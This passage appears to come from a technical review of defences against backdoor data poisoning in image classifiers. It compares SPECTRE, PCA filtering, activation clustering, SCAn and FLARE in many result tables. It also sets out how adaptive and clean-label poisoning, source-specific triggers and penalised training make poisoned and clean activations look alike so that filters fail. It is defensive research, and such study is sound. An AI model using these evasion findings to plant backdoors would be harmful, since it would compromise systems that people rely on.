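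In the two-dimensional example with 5% poison, the second activation has a combined standard deviation of 2.4, and the average poisoned image is 9.5 from the combined mean, or about four standard deviations. Gaussian data would have fewer than one image in 10,000 at least that far out, but here half of the poisoned images are, which is 2.5% of the class. As the algorithm drops such images, its variance estimate falls from 5.75 towards the true value of 1. It drops them only to improve this estimate, and the defender still scores every image afterwards.

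Hayase and colleagues tested what happens without this step. The table shows how many poisoned images the procedure removed with no whitening, with whitening by the ordinary covariance of the suspect class, and with the robust estimate:

| Attack | Poisoned images | No whitening | Ordinary covariance | Robust estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 125 | 0 | 51 | 124 |
| Three pixels | 250 | 0 | 119 | 245 |
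| One sine wave | 500 | 19 | 421 | 493 |
| Two sine waves | 125 | 0 | 0 | 124 |
| Clean-label, corner patches | 125 | 1 | 125 | 125 |

Ordinary whitening often helped because it shrinks the directions in which clean images vary widely. But it also shrinks the direction that contains the poison, and it found none of the poisoned images that used the two sine waves.

### The quantum entropy score

After whitening, there are two natural ways to score an image. The squared length of its whitened vector counts all $k$ directions equally. The squared projection onto the top component of the whitened data counts only one. SPECTRE uses a compromise between them called the quantum entropy (QUE) score:

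$$\tau_i = \frac{\tilde a_i^\top Q\,\tilde a_i}{\operatorname{tr}(Q)}, \qquad Q = \exp\left(\frac{\alpha\,(\tilde\Sigma - I)}{\lVert\tilde\Sigma\rVert_2 - 1}\right)$$

Here $\tilde\Sigma$ is the covariance of all the whitened vectors, and $\lVert\tilde\Sigma\rVert_2$ is their largest variance in any direction. If every image were clean and the estimates were exact, $\tilde\Sigma$ would equal the identity matrix $I$. The exponential is a matrix exponential. The name comes from an optimisation problem involving quantum entropy, whose solution is $Q/\operatorname{tr}(Q)$.

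The formula is easier to read one principal component at a time. If the whitened data have variance $\lambda_j$ along component $j$, and $\lambda_1$ is the largest of these variances, the score is a weighted average of the squared projections with weights

$$w_j = \exp\left(\alpha\,\frac{\lambda_j - 1}{\lambda_1 - 1}\right)$$

When $\alpha = 0$, all the weights are equal and the score is the squared length divided by $k$. As $\alpha$ grows, more of the weight goes to the top component. Hayase and colleagues use $\alpha = 4$ throughout, which gives a weight of $e^4 \approx 55$ to the top component and 1 to any component with the normal variance of 1. If there are 60 components and all but the top one have normal variance, the top one receives about half of the total weight.

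In the split-trigger example, the whitened data have variances of 6, 5.5 and 1. The weights are about 55, 37 and 1, so the score depends on both directions that contain poison and very little on the third.

The table shows how many poisoned images remained for different values of $\alpha$:

| Attack | Poisoned images | α = 0 (squared length) | α = 2 | α = 4 | α = 8 | α = ∞ (top component only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
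| One pixel | 500 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 118 |
| Two pixels | 250 | 69 | 40 | 30 | 49 | 97 |
| Three pixels | 62 | 22 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Squared length did badly against the 62 images with three pixels. So few poisoned images produced a weak signal in only one direction, and the other directions diluted it. The top component did badly against the 500 images with one pixel. Those images varied a lot in many directions, which pulled the top component 35.7° away from the line between the group means. The proof by Tran and colleagues applies only when the variance within both groups is limited, so it doesn't cover poison this spread out.

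An $\alpha$ of 4 was at least as good as the alternatives in every row. But the comparison covers only three attacks, and results vary somewhat between the paper's tables. For a two-pixel attack with 250 images, the main results list 13 remaining images, while this comparison lists 30.

### Results in the original experiments

SPECTRE removed almost all the poison in attacks where the PCA filter removed little or none:

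| Trigger | Poisoned images | ASR without a defence | Removed by the PCA filter | Removed by SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94.2% | 471 | 500 |
| One pixel | 250 | 89.0% | 103 | 249 |
| Two pixels | 500 | 98.7% | 172 | 495 |
| Two pixels | 250 | 88.8% | 9 | 237 |
| Three pixels | 500 | 99.0% | 147 | 486 |
| Three pixels | 250 | 90.8% | 0 | 241 |
| One sine wave | 500 | 97.5% | 19 | 493 |
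| One sine wave | 250 | 96.1% | 2 | 249 |
| Two sine waves | 500 | 99.6% | 176 | 499 |
| Two sine waves | 250 | 98.2% | 10 | 248 |

After SPECTRE and retraining, the ASR was at most 0.4% in all ten cases. Each result comes from one poisoned network and one retrained network, so small differences between rows don't mean much.

All of these attacks labelled trucks as deer. Hayase and colleagues also tried nine other pairs of classes, with less consistent results. With one pixel, SPECTRE removed at least 118 of 125 poisoned images and at least 493 of 500. With three pixels and 125 poisoned images, it removed none of the deer labelled as automobiles and only one of the dogs labelled as cats. The dog-to-cat attack had an ASR of 66.8% after retraining. Even with 500 poisoned images, three pixels were enough for SPECTRE to miss 126 of the airplanes labelled as trucks, which left an ASR of 57.6%.

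They suspect that in these cases the network had already merged the two groups before the layer they examined. If so, choosing a better direction within that layer would not have helped much.

### Too many dimensions and too few images

The robust estimator's guarantee requires on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ examples in $d$ dimensions. The layer in these experiments has 4,096 activations, so $d^2$ alone is about 17 million, while each CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 clean images.

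This is why SPECTRE first reduces the data to $k$ dimensions. But even with $k = 60$ and 10% poison, the guarantee would require roughly 360,000 images, ignoring constants. It therefore doesn't cover the experiments, and the case for SPECTRE rests on its experimental results.

SPECTRE's reduction applies ordinary PCA to the poisoned data before whitening, so it still loses the direction that separates the poison if that direction isn't among the top $k$. A larger $k$ avoids this but includes heavy-tailed directions, in which the clean data are far from Gaussian and many ordinary images lie far from the mean. The estimator can treat these images as corrupted and underestimate the clean variance, and whitening then exaggerates those directions.

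No single $k$ worked for every attack. One clean-label attack with 500 images required a $k$ of at most 55, and the defence could fail completely at $k = 60$. A two-pixel attack with 31 images required a $k$ of at least 85, though it was too weak to work even without a defence.

Hayase and colleagues therefore choose $k$ automatically. They run SPECTRE for each candidate value, whiten the whole class with the covariance of the images it keeps, and calculate the average QUE score. If SPECTRE has removed the right images, the covariance describes clean data and the poison stands out strongly, which raises the average. They select the $k$ with the highest average:

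| Choice of k | Average share of poison removed | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Always 20 | 76.5% | 0.0% |
| Always 100 | 86.8% | 4.0% |
| Automatic | 98.2% | 87.1% |
| Best possible, knowing the poison | 98.6% | 90.3% |

To identify the target class, the defender runs the same procedure on every label and picks the label with the highest average score. This method was correct for every attack with an attack success rate above 33%.

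### The assumed amount of poison

SPECTRE still requires a guess at the number of poisoned images. The guess affects the robust estimate, the choice of $k$ and target class, and how many images are deleted.

The last of these doesn't seem to need to be very precise. In three pixel attacks, once SPECTRE had deleted as many images as were poisoned, further deletions removed little more poison. Guessing too high therefore mainly discards clean images, though a guess that is too low leaves poison in the data. This test varied the number of deletions, so it doesn't show how well the estimator works when given a wrong guess.

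*Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022), which adapts SPECTRE to federated learning, calculates how many clean images SPECTRE deletes when the guess is right. The number ranges from half the number of poisoned images, if SPECTRE catches all the poison, to 1.5 times that number, if it catches none. The proof uses the top-component score ($\alpha = \infty$), presumably because it is simpler to analyse, although this version left 118 poisoned images in the test above.

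### Independent tests of SPECTRE

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, ran SPECTRE against twelve attacks and gave it the target class and the number of poisoned images. On CIFAR-10 it found an average of 86% of the poisoned images, the best result among the eight existing detectors they tested. Six of the other seven had 30 verified clean images per class, which SPECTRE doesn't use.

The average covers a wide range. SPECTRE found 99.8% of the poison when the trigger was a pattern blended into the image, but 53.6% when the attack was WaNet, which warps the image slightly. It found 37.5% for COMBAT, a clean-label attack that used an optimised trigger and poisoned half of the target class.

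Average recall fell to 66% on both CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, probably in part because their classes are small. Poisoning 1% of Tiny ImageNet adds 1,000 poisoned images to a class with only about 500 clean ones. An estimator designed to ignore a corrupt minority will then fit the poisoned majority and treat the clean images as outliers.

Yang and colleagues' results for a simple patch trigger fit this explanation. SPECTRE found 50.8% of the poison and wrongly flagged 0.5% of all clean images in the dataset. Since it examined only the target class, it must have flagged nearly every clean image there. But when poison made up 10% of the target class, SPECTRE found 97% to 100% of it in all three such attacks on CIFAR-10 and in the one on CIFAR-100.

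The original PCA filter also depends on poison being a minority. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested it on CIFAR-10 with 10% poisoning and measured an AUROC of 0.545. The AUROC is the probability that a random poisoned image scores higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance. The paper calls the failure unexplained. But if the 10% refers to the whole dataset and there was one target class, that class contained about as many poisoned images as clean ones. The class mean then lies halfway between the two groups, so both have similar outlier scores even if the top component points directly from one group to the other.

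*Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) tested SPECTRE against FLIP, an attack that flips 3% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and leaves every training image unchanged. SPECTRE reduced the attack success rate from 99.7% to 1.0% when the attack made the network classify triggered trucks as deer, but only from 94.7% to 51.3% when it made the network classify triggered dogs as cats.

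In both cases Dey and Islam deleted 20% of every class, or 10,000 images in total. Knowing the target class would have made a large difference. For dogs and cats, SPECTRE could then have found 83% of the poison while deleting 1,739 clean images. They also found that SPECTRE's scores are not comparable between classes. When they ranked the whole dataset together and deleted the top 2,728 images, 2,372 of them were outside the target class.

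Han and colleagues tested four clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10, each poisoning 10% of the target class. Narcissus optimises the trigger, while the three Wicked attacks use existing triggers but select which images to poison.

| Attack | ASR without a defence | ASR after SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2% | 12.4% |
| Wicked-BadNets (patch) | 89.7% | 89.6% |
| Wicked-Blended (blended pattern) | 93.8% | 56.1% |
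| Wicked-SIG (sine wave) | 93.7% | 76.1% |

These results are much worse than those of Yang and colleagues, who used SPECTRE to find 99.8% of the poison in an ordinary clean-label sine-wave attack at the same poisoning rate. The attacker's choice of images may explain some of the difference, but Yang and colleagues also gave SPECTRE the target class and the exact number of poisoned images.

*Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested SPECTRE against DOORPING, an attack on dataset distillation, which compresses a large training set into a small synthetic one. SPECTRE worked on some datasets but could not separate the poison on CIFAR-10, even when it examined only the target class. Distilled datasets contain very few images, which makes it particularly hard to estimate the covariance that SPECTRE needs.

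## What if poisoned and clean activations look alike?

Whitening can uncover poison that lies along a low-variance direction, but it can't help if the poisoned and clean groups overlap in every direction.

How much they overlap depends on the gap between the group means relative to the ordinary variation. If both groups are bell-shaped with the same covariance $\Sigma$, the direction that separates them best is $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta$. Along it, the means are

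$$d = \sqrt{\Delta^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,\Delta}$$

standard deviations apart. In the two-dimensional example from the previous section, $d$ was 10. Suppose instead that $d$ is 1, and that a class contains 5,000 clean images and 150 poisoned ones. A cutoff halfway between the means puts 31% of each group on the wrong side. A defender who deleted everything beyond it would lose about 1,540 clean images and still miss 46 of the 150 poisoned ones.

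### Why mislabelled poison usually separates

PCA filtering, activation clustering and SPECTRE all assume that poisoned and clean activations form separate clusters in the target class, while the activations in every other class form only one cluster. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) named this assumption latent separability in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*.

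They offer two explanations for why this usually holds. To call a triggered airplane a "bird", a network has to override everything in the picture that looks like an airplane, so it learns a very strong response to the trigger. The network may also learn the trigger as a separate rule that has little to do with its ordinary task. In that case, nothing in training pushes the activations of a triggered airplane toward those of a real bird.

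Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) found evidence in *Demon in the Variant* that the trigger can dominate in this way. They used GTSRB, a dataset of German road signs with 43 classes, and added the trigger and a false label to 200 signs from a single class. The trained network misclassified 54.6% of triggered signs across all classes. When they put the trigger on random images that belonged to no class, the network assigned 98.7% of them to the target class.

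Qi and colleagues tested how well the assumption holds on CIFAR-10. Each attack used 150 poisoned images, 0.3% of the dataset and 3% of the target class. The silhouette score measures how far apart the true clean and poisoned groups are. All figures are averages over three runs.

| Attack | Silhouette score | ASR without a defence | Removed by the PCA filter | ASR after PCA filter | Removed by activation clustering | ASR after clustering |
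|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, false labels | 0.47 | 99.9% | 98.0% | 1.3% | 100% | 1.1% |
| Blended pattern, false labels | 0.26 | 89.0% | 53.8% | 58.6% | 0% | 87.8% |
| Correct labels | 0.40 | 93.6% | 94.4% | 40.8% | 33.3% | 62.2% |
| Source-specific trigger | 0.29 | 96.5% | 62.9% | 96.4% | 33.1% | 65.2% |
| Adaptive, blended pattern | 0.11 | 76.5% | 13.3% | 62.0% | 0% | 76.0% |
| Adaptive, patches | 0.09 | 97.5% | 10.0% | 93.1% | 0% | 97.5% |

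SPECTRE removed at least 96% of the poison in the first four attacks, so the poisoned and clean activations must still have been separable, even where the simpler methods failed. It removed at most 7% in the two adaptive attacks.

### Correctly labelled poison

Chen and colleagues expected activation clustering to work because a network uses different features to classify a real bird and a triggered airplane labelled as a bird. That reasoning fails for clean-label poisoning, where the poisoned image does show a bird. The network can classify it correctly from its wings and beak without responding strongly to the trigger.

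But this also makes the attack weaker, since a network that doesn't need the trigger may not learn it. Attackers therefore prefer images that are hard to classify, or alter images to make them harder to classify. *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that choosing the images more carefully more than doubled one attack's success rate in tests. If the network has to rely on the trigger for those images, some of the separation between poisoned and clean activations should return.

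This may explain why clustering gave mixed results. Against 150 correctly labelled poisoned images, it removed a third of the poison on average and left an ASR of 62.2%. That is almost exactly two thirds of the original 93.6%, so clustering probably removed all the poison in one run and none in the other two. When Qi and colleagues doubled the number of poisoned images to 300, clustering and the PCA filter both removed all of them.

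Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, found clustering less effective. They added the trigger to every test image and measured the network's accuracy. A network without a backdoor should be about as accurate on these images as on ordinary ones, where accuracy was around 86%.

| Correctly labelled attack | No defence | After activation clustering | After the PCA filter |
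|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially altered images, less poison | 75.6% | 82.8% | 85.4% |
| Adversarially altered images, more poison | 41.9% | 51.1% | 85.6% |
| No adversarial alteration, less poison | 71.7% | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| No adversarial alteration, more poison | 52.1% | 56.8% | 71.9% |

The PCA filter did best on the adversarially altered images, which fits the idea that a network relies more on the trigger when the rest of the picture is less useful. But in the same experiments, accuracy on triggered images after PCA filtering was 31%, 14%, 78% and 13% for four attacks with false labels. Latent separability should have made those attacks easier to detect, so detection must depend on more than whether the labels are correct.

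### Triggers that work for only some classes

A source-specific trigger changes the network's answer only when it appears on images from one class, the source class. To train this behavior, the attacker also includes triggered images from other classes with their correct labels. The trigger alone no longer determines the answer, so the network has to combine it with the features of the source class. This breaks the assumption that the trigger dominates the activations.

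In one experiment by Tang and colleagues, the trigger worked on 97% of images from the source class and 12% of images from other classes. When they projected the target class onto its top two principal components, the poisoned and clean images were mixed together.

They also tested whether activation clustering could identify the poisoned class. With the threshold set to catch 95% of poisoned classes, clustering raised no false alarms against ordinary triggers. Against source-specific triggers, its false-positive rate was 77.5% on the road signs and 21.1% on CIFAR-10. They say the PCA filter fails too, but give no figures. Qi and colleagues found that the PCA filter removed 62.9% of the poison but barely changed the attack success rate, because the roughly 56 poisoned images that remained were enough to teach the network the trigger.

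### SCAn

Tang and colleagues proposed a defence called the Statistical Contamination Analyzer, or SCAn, which uses the other classes to learn what ordinary variation looks like. It treats each activation vector as the sum of two parts:

$$r = \mu_t + e$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the same for every image in class $t$, and $e$ is the variation within the class, such as pose or lighting. SCAn assumes that $e$ has the same covariance $S$ in every class. The method has four steps:

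1. Estimate $S$ from a small set of verified clean images from all classes.
2. Split each class into two groups. Start with a random split, compute the group means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, and project the images onto $S^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_2)$. Assign each image to the group on its side of the midpoint, and repeat until the groups stop changing.
3. Calculate how much better two centres fit the class than one, where $c_i$ is the group that image $i$ belongs to:

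$$J_t = \sum_i \Big[(r_i-\mu_t)^\top S^{-1}(r_i-\mu_t) - (r_i-\mu_{c_i})^\top S^{-1}(r_i-\mu_{c_i})\Big]$$

4. Flag any class whose $J_t$ is far from the median across classes.

If the split matches the real groups and the centres are their averages, $J_t$ equals $n\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta^\top S^{-1}\Delta$. This is how much k-means reduces the total squared distance when it separates the poisoned examples from the clean ones, except that SCAn whitens the data first.

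In the two-dimensional example with 5% poison, separating the poison reduces the squared distance by 4.75 per image, but cutting the class in half along its widest axis reduces it by 5.7, so k-means makes the wrong split. After whitening, the wrong split reduces the squared distance by only 0.64, while separating the poison still reduces it by 4.75.

At the same 95% detection rate, SCAn's false-positive rate against source-specific triggers was 0.15% on the road signs and zero on CIFAR-10. Verified images equal to 0.3% of the dataset were enough. In another test, SCAn still worked when up to 17% of the supposedly clean images were poisoned. Its weak point was attacks that used several triggers at once, each with its own target class. With a clean set equal to 1% of the dataset, it began to miss poisoned classes at eight or more triggers.

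Independent results for SCAn are less consistent. Qi and colleagues found that it removed all the source-specific poison on CIFAR-10 and reduced the ASR to 0.5%, but it removed none on the German road signs. They had poisoned 0.3% of that dataset with false labels, compared with 2% in the original tests. Since $J_t$ is roughly proportional to the amount of poison, the smaller share could explain the failure. The PCA filter caught 97.5% of the same poison but deleted 17.8% of the clean images.

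The shared-covariance assumption is also more plausible for some data than for others. Tang and colleagues justify it with faces and road signs, where every class varies in similar ways, but classes such as dogs and trucks have less in common.

### Training that penalises the difference

An attacker who controls the training can directly make poisoned and clean activations overlap. Tan and Shokri trained a second network to tell the two apart, and penalised the main network whenever the second one succeeded. The defender then used the resulting network's activations to filter the training data, and retrained.

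Poison made up 31% of the target class in CIFAR-10 and 46% in the road signs. With a removal budget of 1.5 times the poison, the PCA filter deleted about 47% and 69% of those classes, so even random deletion would have removed much of the poison:

| Network and dataset | Poison left, ordinary training | Poison left, penalised training | Expected from random deletion | ASR after PCA filter, penalised training | ASR after clustering, penalised training |
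|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.7% | 63.0% | 54% | 97.3% | 76.4% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 2.4% | 46.9% | 54% | 97.3% | 96.2% |
| DenseNet, road signs | 1.5% | 68.5% | 31% | 89.9% | 91.4% |
| VGG, road signs | 0.6% | 54.4% | 31% | 90.3% | 74.3% |

On the road signs, the filter did much worse than chance, so it must have deleted clean images at a higher rate than poisoned ones. The clustering results are biased in the defence's favour, because Tan and Shokri assumed that the defender always deleted the cluster with the higher share of poison.

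A defender who has the data can counter this attack by training a new network on it, which the PCA filter's first step already requires. The new network produces ordinary activations, because the attack changes only the network and the poisoned images are the same in both "poison left" columns. The attack is a serious problem for someone who receives a trained network and relies on its activations, but it doesn't show that altered data alone can defeat the filter.

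### Adaptive poisoning

Qi and colleagues tried to reduce the separation by changing only the data. In their attacks, some triggered images from all classes keep their correct labels. A network that responded too strongly to the trigger would misclassify those images, so it has to use the rest of the picture too. The triggers in the training data are also weaker and more varied than the one the attacker uses later, which helps keep the poisoned images from forming a tight cluster.

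This worked against all four defences tested. Activation clustering and SCAn removed none of the poison on CIFAR-10, and the PCA filter removed 10% to 13%. That is better than chance, since the PCA filter deletes 4.5% of the dataset at this budget, but after retraining the attack success rate was still 62.0% in one attack and 93.1% in the other.

The attacks have limits. Adding more correctly labelled images with the trigger made the blended attack harder to detect, but its ASR fell from 89.0% with no such images to 56.5% with 450. When the number of mislabelled images rose to 1,000, the defences started to find them again. The PCA filter's performance also depended on the type of network. It removed more than half of the poison in a VGG network but only about 3% in MobileNet-V2, a network designed for phones.

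Qi and colleagues could still see a difference between poisoned and clean activations when they used their knowledge of which images were poisoned to find the best boundary between the two groups. They leave open whether an attacker who controls only the data can remove this difference completely.

Defences that don't look for clusters may still work. Neural attention distillation fine-tunes a copy of the network on clean images, then uses the copy to retrain the original. It cut the attack success rate of the two adaptive attacks to 9.5% and 19.5%, but clean accuracy fell from about 92% to 81%.

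### Can a trigger be told from a natural feature?

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that no method can distinguish a trigger from a natural feature without assumptions about the data or the attack. Classical robust statistics starts with a description of clean data, such as a bell curve, and looks for points that don't fit it, but nobody has a comparable description of natural photographs.

They give two examples from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. In the first, they pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats and left the labels alone. The trained network became more likely to predict "cat" whenever a hat appeared. In the second, they left the training data unchanged and found that adding a tennis ball to a picture could make a network classify it as "tennis ball". They also cite a similar result for CIFAR-10, where antlers make a network more likely to predict "deer".

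The examples are persuasive about detectors that make no assumptions. But they are illustrations rather than a proof, and they don't rule out a detector whose assumptions are true of the data. Defenders often know something useful. An airplane labelled "bird" is an error whether or not grey pixels are natural, so the argument is much stronger for correctly labelled poison. A set of verified images also shows what clean data look like, which is how SCAn avoids the problem.

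It's also unclear how much it matters where a feature came from. If a network labels anything with a hat as a cat, its owner would probably want to fix that even if no attacker caused it. But a filter can't simply delete every rare feature. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that many features that help a network on new images appear in only a few training examples.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows a stronger result for attackers who train the model themselves. A malicious trainer with a secret key can produce a backdoored model that looks exactly like an honestly trained one. This works even if someone verifies that the trainer followed the prescribed algorithm, because the trainer can manipulate the random numbers it uses. The result doesn't apply to the airplane example, where the attacker controls neither the training nor the random numbers.

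### Looking for the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues replace latent separability with another assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the network's average output on images with feature $\phi$, after training on $k$ other images that have it. In their experiments, the output is how strongly the network favours an image's given label over the alternatives. The strength of the feature is the effect of one more such image:

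$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

A successful backdoor has to be strong at some number of poisoned images between 0 and $p$, because the attack fails with none and works with all $p$. Its average strength over that range is $(g_\phi(p)-g_\phi(0))/p$. If another feature in equally many images were stronger, it would make a better trigger than the attacker's.

To estimate these effects, they trained 100,000 small networks per experiment, each on a random half of CIFAR-10. They then searched for groups of images that had the greatest influence on one another and deleted the highest-scoring 10% of the dataset. In all eight experiments, accuracy on triggered images was then within one percentage point of accuracy on ordinary ones. Clean accuracy was 1.6 to 3.3 points lower than without a defence.

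The assumption failed at first in one experiment with a large amount of mislabelled poison. Half of the poison was enough to teach the network the trigger, so adding one more poisoned image had almost no effect and the measured strength was close to zero. Using the estimated strength to detect poison gave an AUROC of only 0.61. Training on 30% of the data instead of 50% raised it to 0.99, but a defender who doesn't know which images are poisoned has no obvious way to choose that percentage. In this form, the method also requires far too much compute for large models.

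### Examining other layers

An easier option is to look for the poison in a different layer. Hayase and colleagues suspected that SPECTRE sometimes failed because the network had already made poisoned and clean activations alike before the layer the defender examined. In that case, an earlier layer might still separate them.

Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024) found in *FLARE* that poisoned and clean activations can look alike. They plotted activations from several layers for all-to-all attacks, which give triggered images from each class the label of the next class, and for untargeted attacks, which give them random labels. For an all-to-all patch attack, poisoned and clean images were separate in some early and middle layers but less so in deeper ones. For an all-to-all attack that slightly warped each image, most layers showed no clear separation. No single layer would have been a good choice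 for every attack.

FLARE therefore combines activations from all the layers. It rescales them to make them comparable, takes the most unusual value from each feature map (the grid of outputs from one filter in a layer), and joins these values into one vector per image. It then splits the whole dataset into two clusters, leaving out as many of the last layers as needed to keep clean images from different classes together. It treats the more cohesive cluster as poison, because images with the same trigger should be more alike than ordinary images.

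Hou and colleagues report that FLARE worked against 22 attacks and resisted adaptive ones. But in their main experiments they poisoned 10% of the whole dataset, or about 5,000 images on CIFAR-10, whereas Qi and colleagues used 150 mislabelled images in their adaptive attacks. FLARE's success at the higher rate is therefore weak evidence that it would work at the lower one.

### Higher-order statistics

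Two groups can have the same mean and still differ in how their activations vary together. Suppose two neurons output (1, 1) or (−1, −1) for clean images, and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) for poisoned ones. Both groups have a mean of zero, so $\Delta$ is zero and the poison leaves no spectral signature. If most images are clean, the top principal component runs along (1, 1). Clean images then have an outlier score of 2 and poisoned images a score of 0, so a PCA filter would delete only clean images. The product of the two outputs still separates the groups, because it is 1 for every clean image and −1 for every poisoned one.

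A Gram matrix contains such products for every pair of features. Hou and colleagues cite a detector by Ma and others that uses Gram matrices to compare poisoned and clean images. The detector can find differences that a comparison of means would miss, but it too concentrates on the final hidden layer. Hou and colleagues think more advanced attacks can easily evade methods that depend on one layer.

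### Training the poison apart

All of these methods look for a difference that ordinary training produces, but a defender can also change the training to create one. Hou and colleagues describe a method by Qi and others that makes a backdoored network unlearn its ordinary features and then checks which predictions stay the same. If the network relies on the trigger to classify poisoned images, its predictions for them should not change. An attacker who made the poison hard to detect after ordinary training may not have prepared for this.

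The method works only if the trigger is easier to learn than ordinary features, or at least separate from them. In tests by Hou and colleagues, the attack success rate (ASR) of ordinary attacks with one target class approached 100% within the first ten passes through the data. In all-to-all attacks, the network learned the backdoor more slowly than its normal task, and in untargeted attacks the ASR stayed near zero during those ten passes. In both kinds of attack, disturbing the network's weights also changed its predictions for poisoned and clean images by similar amounts, which left little for this kind of defence to detect.

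The method also needs some verified clean images, and 2026 tests by Han and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues suggest caution about relying on them. One poisoned image in the verified set can ruin a detector, and SPECTRE outperformed several detectors that had such a set.

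## Why can a filter remove poison and leave the attack working?

A filter can delete most of the poisoned examples and still fail, because the network learns the trigger from the ones that remain. The attack success rate after retraining depends on how many remain, but not in proportion, and halving the number of poisoned examples often barely lowers it.

### How much poison an attack needs

Hayase and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with 15 to 500 poisoned images and no defence. The second column below gives the recall a filter would need to reduce 500 poisoned images to each number.

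| Poisoned images | Recall needed, starting from 500 | ASR, one pixel | ASR, one sine wave | ASR, clean-label corner patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0% | 94.2% | 97.5% | 88.1% |
| 250 | 50% | 89.0% | 96.1% | 93.2% |
| 125 | 75% | 62.7% | 91.2% | 84.3% |
| 62 | 88% | 33.1% | 74.4% | 85.6% |
| 31 | 94% | 7.5% | 31.8% | 5.1% |
| 15 | 97% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.8% |

Against the single-pixel attack, a filter that finds half of the 500 poisoned images lowers the ASR by only five points. A filter that finds three quarters leaves 125 images and an ASR of 63%. One that finds 90% leaves 50 images, and the ASR should be about 25%. With 62 poisoned images, the network still misclassified a third of the triggered trucks, although Hayase and colleagues describe the attack as ineffective at about 64.

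The other two triggers need fewer images. With 62 left, the sine wave still works three times out of four. Results for the single pixel vary with the pair of classes. These figures are for trucks labelled as deer, and in nine other pairs, 125 images gave an ASR between 76% and 96%.

The curve probably has this shape because the network can fit the poisoned images in two ways. It can memorise a handful of mislabelled trucks one by one. Once there are enough of them, it is easier to learn the trigger they share, and after that more examples add little to the attack.

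The number of poisoned examples can also matter more than their share of the data. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) attacked models that learn to match images with captions, and 300 poisoned examples worked as well in a dataset of 3 million as in one of 50,000. With 75, the attack weakened only when the dataset grew beyond a million. If image classifiers behave similarly, a filter that removes a fixed share of the poison protects large datasets less well. When 0.5% of the whole dataset is poisoned, a filter with 90% recall leaves 25 poisoned examples in a dataset of 50,000, but 1,500 in one of 3 million.

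### What happens after real filtering

The curve may not apply exactly to filtered data, since the images that survive a filter are the ones with the lowest outlier scores and not a random sample. Hayase and colleagues' own results allow a check. They ran the PCA filter on ten single-pixel attacks with 500 poisoned images each, all with an ASR of at least 94% beforehand:

| Attack | Recall | Poisoned images left | ASR after retraining |
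|---|---|---|---|
| Ships labelled frog | 98% | 9 | 0.1% |
| Cats labelled ship | 98% | 9 | 0.4% |
| Trucks labelled deer | 94% | 29 | 0.4% |
| Horses labelled airplane | 92% | 41 | 4.4% |
| Dogs labelled cat | 85% | 77 | 35.7% |
| Birds labelled dog | 83% | 83 | 68.2% |
| Airplanes labelled truck | 79% | 103 | 65.5% |
| Deer labelled automobile | 57% | 217 | 99.4% |
| Frogs labelled bird | 52% | 238 | 98.1% |
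| Automobiles labelled horse | 39% | 305 | 93.3% |

These results fit the curve fairly well. Filtering defeated the attack when about 40 or fewer poisoned images remained, and made almost no difference when more than 200 remained. In between, the attack still worked between a third and two thirds of the time after filtering removed around 80% of the poisoned images.

The number of poisoned images left after filtering is a much poorer guide to attack success across different attacks. In one of Tran and colleagues' runs, 57 poisoned airplane images survived and the attack success rate (ASR) was 2.0%. In tests by Qi and colleagues, roughly the same number of images with a source-specific trigger gave an ASR of 96.4%.

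The same thing happened in an experiment on speech data. In *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification*, Thebaud, Joshi and colleagues (2026) added a quiet clap to 5,407 recordings of various words and labelled them "left". The PCA filter removed 70% of the poisoned recordings, but about 1,600 remained, and the attack success rate was 99.5%. Deleting 30% of the data at random gave the same rate. The conditions were bad for PCA because the poisoned recordings outnumbered the 3,577 real examples of "left".

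The paper's own defence deletes recordings whose label is in the minority among similar-sounding ones, and it removed at least 97.5% of the poison in nearly every test. But when it could delete only from the most suspicious class, the attack success rate was 36% with about 11 claps labelled "on" left in the data, and 25% with about 130 barks labelled "left". When it could delete from every class, it removed the same share of the claps labelled "on", and the attack success rate was 7.6%.

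### A test on ImageNet and road signs

Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *PiDAn*, ran the PCA filter on harder images than CIFAR-10's. For ten pairs of ImageNet classes, they added 400 poisoned images to the 800 clean ones in the target class. For three pairs of German road signs, they added 800 poisoned images. The filter deleted the highest-scoring 15% of images.

| Dataset | Poison removed | ASR before filtering | ASR after retraining |
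|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0 of 400 | 93.1% | 96.6% |
| ImageNet | 56 of 400 | 91.1% | 93.1% |
| ImageNet | 72 of 400 | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| ImageNet | 74 of 400 | 89.2% | 86.9% |
| ImageNet | 87 of 400 | 82.3% | 73.9% |
| ImageNet | 100 of 400 | 70.8% | 70.0% |
| ImageNet | 126 of 400 | 78.5% | 68.6% |
| ImageNet | 157 of 400 | 86.8% | 67.7% |
| ImageNet | 163 of 400 | 73.9% | 54.6% |
| ImageNet | 174 of 400 | 86.2% | 83.1% |
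| Road signs | 23 of 800 | 70.7% | 76.9% |
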